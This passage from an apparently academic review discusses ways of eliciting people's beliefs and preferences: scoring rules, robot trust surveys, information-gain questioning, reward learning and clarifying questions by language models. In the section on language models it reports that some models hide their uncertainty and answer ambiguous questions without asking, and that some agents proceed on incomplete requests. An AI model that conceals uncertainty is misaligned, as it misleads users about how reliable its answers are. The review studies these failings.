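Suppose a teenager leaves school at 16. She may think that two more years would hardly raise her pay, or she may expect a large rise but dislike school too much to stay. An economist who assumes that she knows the real returns to schooling may badly misjudge how much she dislikes it. Observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, so Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends that economists measure expectations directly, as probabilities, rather than assuming what they are. Researchers can then use people's answers to test or replace their assumptions.

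Self-reports are imperfect, but the alternative is often an untested assumption, such as that Ana and Ben know the true chance of rain damage. An agent with a particular decision to make may also need very little information from the answer. Ana's and Ben's choices have already shown that the believed probability p times the cost of damage D is 6. At the true probability of 0.1, the open route is better if 0.1 × D is less than 5, which means that D is below 50 and p is above 0.12. The agent could therefore ask, "Do you think rain damages the robot on more than about one trip in eight?" Ana would say yes and Ben would say no, and each would get the right route.

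Asking works only if the answer describes the belief that guided the person's choices. If Ana says 0.5 but chose her routes on a vague sense that damage is rare, dividing 6 by 0.5 gives the wrong cost. The pendulum results show that this mismatch can happen with beliefs about motion. It seems less likely with a belief about rain damage, which people probably form and use in words.

### Paying people for honest probabilities

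Economists have designed payments that make honesty the best policy for someone reporting a probability. One of the most popular is the binarized scoring rule. In the version that Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested, a computer picks a red or a blue urn, and a participant reports the probability q that it picked the red one. The participant then has a chance of winning $8:

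chance of winning if the urn is red = 1 − (1 − q)²

chance of winning if the urn is blue = 1 − q²

For someone who believes that the probability of red is p, the overall chance of winning is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) · (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p. For someone who thinks red has an 80% chance, the options look like this:

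| Reported probability of red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The prize is fixed and only the chance of winning it varies, so people do best by answering honestly, even if they dislike risk. An earlier rule paid different amounts for different reports, which gave cautious people a reason to move their answers towards 50%.

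To test whether people report honestly in practice, Danz and colleagues told participants the probability of red, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report it. Any other answer counted as false. They told everyone that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chances of winning for each report they considered, while another received no numbers about the incentives. Each group had about 60 students.

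The group that saw the numbers gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the other group. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. False reports in the first group tended to move towards 50%, with an average error of about 17 percentage points. A third group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, and it gave false reports 32.5% of the time, still well above the rate without numbers. A fourth group learned the incentives gradually from feedback, and its rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

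This may be because, as the table shows, reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point overall, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Some participants wrote that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. In a further test, participants chose among the pairs of chances without having to report a belief, and most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

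A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the centre, but it used the original data, so it checks the analysis rather than whether other people behave the same way. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the most popular payment schemes discourage truthful answers. Still, Danz and colleagues' 2022 paper cites studies in which people reported beliefs more accurately when researchers paid for accuracy. In their own experiment, the best approach was to promise participants that honesty paid and leave out the payment formula, which only one of 60 asked to see.

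A pull towards 50% matters little for Ana, whose belief is already 50%, but it could harm Ben. If he reports 0.15 instead of 0.05, his overall chance of the prize falls by only one percentage point, while his chance of winning if the robot is damaged rises from 10% to 28%. The agent would then divide 6 by 0.15, estimate his cost of damage at 40 instead of 120, and send his robot into the rain. Each trip would cost him 12 instead of 5. Scoring rules are therefore least safe for beliefs about rare disasters, where the agent most needs an accurate answer.

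They also require an event that everyone can check. An agent can see whether the robot was damaged and pay accordingly, but no event shows whether someone told the truth about how much they mind a wet robot.

### What behaviour revealed about trust

Pynadath and colleagues used their surveys to test how much a robot could learn without asking. Because the robot's findings were the same for everyone in a given mission, each student's behaviour could be represented as a sequence of 15 decisions to follow or ignore its advice. To predict a student's answers, the method found the other students whose sequences differed from that student's in the fewest places and used the distribution of their answers as its forecast.

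In the second mission, for example, one group of students ignored the robot whenever its confidence was below 90%. When asked whether the robot was capable of performing its tasks, one of five other students in this group had answered 4 out of 7, one had answered 5 and three had answered 6, so the method gave the next student a 60% chance of answering 6. A baseline that used everyone's answers, regardless of behaviour, gave 23%. The student answered 6, so the method beat the baseline.

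| Survey item | Students for whom behaviour beat the baseline | The same, using only common behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is capable of performing its tasks | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| I feel confident about the robot's sensors | 82.4% | 73.6% |
| I understand how the robot makes its decisions | 68.2% | 52.3% |
| I understand how the robot's camera works | 66.6% | 50.2% |
| I can trust the decisions I would make without the robot | 64.8% | 42.4% |

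The last column uses only sequences that at least five students shared. The wording of the last two items is shortened.

Behaviour was thus a better guide to how capable students thought the robot was than to how well they thought they understood it. The percentages count how often the forecast gave the right answer a higher probability than the baseline did, even if only 24% against 23%, so they do not measure accuracy. Randomly chosen neighbours would not necessarily beat the baseline half the time, because with five neighbours, one matching answer gives a forecast of 20%, which beats a baseline of 19% but not one of 21%. Pynadath and colleagues do not report how often random neighbours would have beaten the baseline, so the difference between the items is more informative than the percentages.

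It is hard to infer understanding from behaviour because a student who thinks the robot never errs and one who thinks it sometimes errs without warning may both follow every recommendation. With the half of the robots that never stated their confidence, students mostly either followed all the advice or never wore the gear. Pynadath and colleagues say that recognising understanding may require better models or input from the person. A robot could infer trust from behaviour, even partway through a mission, and use its few questions to ask about what it cannot infer this way.

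However, the survey asked about understanding in a way that Rozenblit and Keil found unreliable. A student who agrees that they understand how the camera works may be wrong. All the robots had a faulty camera that could not detect armed gunmen, so the question "Would the robot notice a gunman?" would have had a correct answer and tested a belief that mattered to the task.

### Asking people about AI systems

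In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a language model's answers and estimate the probability that each was correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence.

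In the study, people gave a probability that researchers could compare with the facts to see how far off they were and in which direction. If people had only voted between answers, researchers could not have distinguished such a belief from a preference for detail. But these estimates were about single answers, and users' beliefs about what a system will do with an instruction, a file or a password are closer to beliefs about dynamics.

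*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, warns that easy access to AI answers may strengthen people's belief that they understand things they can only look up. If so, users' ratings of how well they understand an AI system could become less reliable as systems get better at explaining themselves. Asking a user to predict what the system will do next avoids this problem, and the agent can compare the prediction with what happens.

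## Questions chosen by an algorithm or asked by a language model

Asking a user to predict what a system will do helps only if the agent picks situations where people with different beliefs would answer differently. In most situations, even people with quite different beliefs would give the same answer. Researchers have developed ways to choose questions automatically, and language models can now write their own.

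### What an answer is worth

The usual measure of a question is its expected information gain, which is how much the agent can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty. If the agent gives a probability P(m) to each candidate m for what the person believes, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H = −Σ P(m) · log₂ P(m), summing over every candidate m

Two equally probable candidates give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected gain from a question q is

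gain(q) = H now − Σ P(answer | q) · H after that answer, summing over every possible answer

Suppose the parcel robot's agent knows that its user is either like Ana, who puts the probability of rain damage at 0.5, or like Ben, who puts it at 0.05, and considers the two equally likely. It could ask, "Which route would you choose?" Ana and Ben would each name the covered route 73% of the time, so neither answer would change the agent's probabilities, and the information gain is 0 bits. Or it could ask, "Do you expect damage on more than one open trip in eight?" If people's answers match their beliefs 90% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability of Ana's belief to 0.9, and a "no" does the same for Ben's. Either answer reduces the agent's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

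An informative answer can still be useless. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead value a question by how much its answer should improve the result:

value(q) = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

At the true damage probability of 0.1, the open route costs Ana 1.2 a trip and Ben 12. An agent that can't tell them apart should use the covered route, which costs 5. If it asks about damage and acts on the answer, the average cost falls to 3.64, so the question is worth 1.36 a trip. If the true probability were 0.02, the open route would be better for both of them. The answer would still provide 0.53 bits of information but would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the agent's choice of route.

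### Quizzing people about a robot

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, use information gain to find out what someone expects a robot to do. Their system then picks a personalized policy summary, a set of examples of the robot's behaviour meant to correct that person's mistaken expectations. They considered asking people to describe their beliefs, but found that people often knew too little about the robot to do so and that descriptions were hard to convert into probabilities.

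Their system starts with a list of candidate policies that the person might expect the robot to follow. In one task, a robot has to put out a fire, clear debris, deliver a first-aid kit and collect medicine, and the 24 candidates are the possible orders. The system then repeats three steps:

1. Choose the situation in which the person's answer should leave the least uncertainty about which candidate they have in mind.
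2. Show a picture of it, ask what the robot will do, and offer the robot's five actions as answers.
3. After a quiz of four such questions, find the candidate that best explains the answers and raise its probability.

With Qian and colleagues' settings, the third step multiplies every candidate's probability by two-thirds and adds one-third to the winner's. If all 24 candidates start out equally probable and the same one wins every time, its probability rises from 4% to 36%, then 57%, then 72%. Simulated users with one dominant expectation gave it a probability of 70%, so three wins in a row brought the estimate close to the correct value. The system had an acceptable estimate after about three quizzes, or 12 questions.

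The system needs so few questions because its list of candidate policies is short. Identifying one of 24 candidates takes 4.6 bits of information, and a question with five possible answers can supply up to 2.3. But the system can only match people to policies on its list, so it will assign someone with a different idea of the robot to the nearest one.

The results with people were weaker. Qian and colleagues told 33 online participants what the robot was trying to do, gave them three quizzes per task, and checked whether the system could identify the policy each participant had been told about. In the rescue task, the system identified the right policy for 12 participants and a nearly identical one for seven more. In a second task, about which door a robot would drive to, it identified the right policy for only two participants and a nearly identical one for 12.

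These figures may understate how well the system infers beliefs. Participants' own predictions matched the description on an average of only 9.09 of 12 questions in the rescue task and 5.97 of 12 in the door task. Some participants evidently didn't expect what they had been told to expect, and the system may have inferred their actual beliefs correctly. There is no way to tell from this study, which has no other record of what they believed.

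A second study tested whether the answers were useful. Thirty students learned how a robot behaved and then had to work out what had changed after a "software update". All took quizzes, but the system used the answers to choose examples for only half of them. Those students scored higher on questions about the robot's goals, with 86% compared with 71% in the door task and 88% compared with 77% in the rescue task. Participants seemed to accept the questioning. Sixteen of the 30 said they would spend a quarter of their learning time on questions, and eight said they would spend half.

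The quizzes measure expected behaviour, which depends on beliefs about both dynamics and goals. To isolate beliefs about dynamics, the agent would have to specify the action and ask what happens next: "The robot drives onto the hardwood. Where will it be a minute later?" The same method could choose such questions, but Qian and colleagues did not test any.

### Learning values during a game

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that asks about values while it works. Each player commanded three robot scouts crossing an unfamiliar map with hidden bombs. The four goals were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore and collect resources. The researchers told the player, but not the scouts, how much each goal mattered as a percentage. In each round, every scout proposed a move and the player accepted or rejected it.

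The scouts assumed that players were noisily rational and trying to teach them, so that a player would tend to choose, from the eight possible combinations of answers in a round, the one that moved the scouts' estimate closest to the true percentages.

The scouts proposed whatever seemed best at the time, rather than choosing proposals by information gain. Yuan and colleagues argue that the most informative proposal is often the one the scouts are least sure about, and that making it would give players a poor impression of the system. Proposing what seemed best also showed players what the scouts had misunderstood. If all three ignored a suspicious device, a player who cared about bombs could see the mistake.

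The analysis covers 135 students in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals. The second also saw a short reason, such as a route being among the fastest. The third also saw the costs of each proposal and how the scouts' priorities were changing. The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

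| What players saw | Correlation between the scouts' ranking and the true one | Average length of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 21 minutes |
| Proposals with a short reason | 0.4 | 23 minutes |
| Proposals with a full explanation | 0.5 | 32 minutes |

The scouts' accuracy levelled off after about four of the game's roughly 16 rounds. The groups already differed by then, so explaining the proposals helped more than continuing to ask. The difference between the short and full explanations was not significant.

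Yuan and colleagues say the scouts ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance correctly at this point. Four goals make six pairs, and ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best group's correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 75%. The analysis excludes 13 players as statistical outliers, which may make the scouts look more accurate than they were.

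Yuan and colleagues think explanations helped because players who understood the scouts' current estimate could correct it better. The explanations may also have helped more simply, by telling players what a route would achieve. A player who rejects an unexplained route may dislike its result or may have misjudged what the result will be. Players who are told that the route is fast are less likely to misjudge it, so their answers are better evidence of their values.

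### Choosing how to ask

An agent can also choose the form of a question. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot knows its task but not which side effects, such as breaking a vase, people mind. It can ask for feedback such as approval of an action, a ranking of two actions, a correction or a demonstration. Some forms reveal more than others. If a person only disapproves, the robot can't tell the mild damage of a vase falling on carpet from the worse damage of one falling on a hard floor.

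The robot first picks situations similar to those where it has been most wrong. It then picks the form f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will respond to form f, and C(f) is how burdensome responding is for them. The second term favours forms the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the number of rounds so far, n_f is how often the robot has received feedback in form f, and ε is a small constant. Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f the information gain, but a larger V_f lowers the score. The formula makes sense if we read V_f as the gap that remains between people's feedback and the robot's model after the robot has learned from form f.

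In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. The robot learned quickly from corrections, but they required constant supervision. Approvals were easier to give, but the robot needed more of them. The best order for the forms of feedback differed between tasks, which is a reason to let the robot choose. The simulation assumed that people's feedback was accurate and that the robot already knew how much effort each form took. There was no user study.

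*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in the same mathematical terms. In one, the person assigns a number to a state and action, which is close to being asked for a value directly. *CRED* (2026) also designs the environments in which people compare behaviours. In its study with 25 people, the learned reward for a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons that target what the robot doesn't yet know, explains their purpose to the person, and needs only ten per task.

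### Do language models ask when they should?

All of these systems choose from questions or formats that a designer has defined. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) removed that restriction by having a language model interview people in ordinary language and use their answers to make later decisions. An assistant can now ask about something its designers never listed, if it notices that something is missing.

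Older models rarely asked clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked whether they were, but almost always answered them when simply given the question. The Claude 3.5 models asked most often, but for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant documents made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and so teaches models to hide uncertainty.

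Later models ask more, though often badly. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two open research agents on incomplete requests. The agents often failed to notice missing information, and even when they noticed, they often went ahead without asking. Their reports met users' needs less well but remained just as well supported by their sources, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

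What an agent fails to ask about matters too. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks with parts of the instructions missing or ambiguous. Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Unclear restrictions lowered it by only two points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed the restrictions by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the agents' questions would have allowed them to complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the violations. An agent that can't identify its goal has an obvious reason to ask, but one that doesn't know a file is off limits can finish the task without any sign of a problem.

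Training can make an agent better at deciding whether to ask a question. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged whether a question was needed with 83.95% accuracy across vague and clear instructions.

### How many questions people will answer

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask about missing details. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 28% to 78%. When it couldn't ask any, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

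They then asked 76 people to reproduce a photograph by describing it to an assistant, which could ask up to 15 questions before generating the image. Participants could stop answering whenever they liked and gave a median of three answers per image.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per image | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time per image | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
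| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Improvement in the final description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People answered fewer questions and got better results, although each question took more reading and writing. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough, so their patience may depend on how useful the questions seem. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar reduction in questions in software engineering, with a simulated user. Its trained model matched GPT-5's score of 36.80% while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1.

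Participants in the image study could see the photograph throughout and only had to report what was in it. This is much easier than deciding how much they would mind a robot getting wet.

### When being asked makes people less careful

Better answers do not guarantee better decisions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke a stated requirement, perhaps by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

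| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's followed preferences chosen at random. But a recommendation that suits someone's preferences can still miss their deadline. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation whose fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out the fault (23% against 37%).

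The questions give an agent that learns from acceptance better information about preferences, but then make people's approval less reliable. If the agent treats every accepted recommendation as one that met the person's needs, it will conclude that they care less about deadlines than they do.

### Working out a false belief without asking

An assistant that could infer its user's false beliefs from conversation would need to ask fewer questions. Psychologists test this kind of inference with stories in which a character misses something, and language models solve the classic versions. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how models do this, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found components that track any mismatch between a representation, such as a belief or an outdated photograph, and the current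 state of the world.

Small changes to the stories can expose errors. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. If the bag is transparent, they can see the popcorn, but a model may still answer that they expect chocolate. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many such errors come from misunderstanding the physical situation, such as what a transparent bag lets someone see, rather than from an inability to represent beliefs. To guard against lucky answers, *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives credit only when a model gets both the true-belief and the false-belief version of a story right, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score zero.

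Success on these stories is weak evidence that a model can infer a real user's false beliefs about dynamics. The stories describe what the character saw, and the character is wrong about the current state, such as what is in a bag. An owner who wrongly thinks their vacuum can clean hardwood may never say anything that reveals the mistake, and then even an assistant with an excellent understanding of beliefs would have no evidence of it.

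### What remains of the objection

These results weaken two reasons for thinking direct querying is impractical. The first is that it takes too many questions. Asking about every entry in T_H is unnecessary if a short list covers the plausible beliefs, or if only one or two of those beliefs would change what the agent does. The second is that it burdens users. They seem willing to answer about three questions when the task allows a pause, although a Lunar Lander player still can't answer any in mid-descent.

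However, a short list can leave out the belief that matters. A language model can ask open questions that go beyond the list, but the violations in *AM-Bench* suggest that agents often don't ask about what they have no reason to suspect.

Qian and colleagues' quizzes partly avoid the difficulty of putting beliefs into words, since people only have to pick an action, but the study doesn't show that the answers match the beliefs people act on. We also learn little from these studies about whether people make up values when asked, because Yuan and colleagues assigned the values and Pranav M R and colleagues supplied the photograph. Zheng and colleagues' participants checked the recommendations much less carefully, which strengthens the worry that questions change the people who answer them.

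Almost all of this evidence is about preferences, goals and expected behaviour. Gong and Zhang still provide some of the most relevant evidence that it is feasible to ask people what they believe a robot's actions will do. They asked people how likely a robot was to spill coffee and how well a car would brake on sleet.
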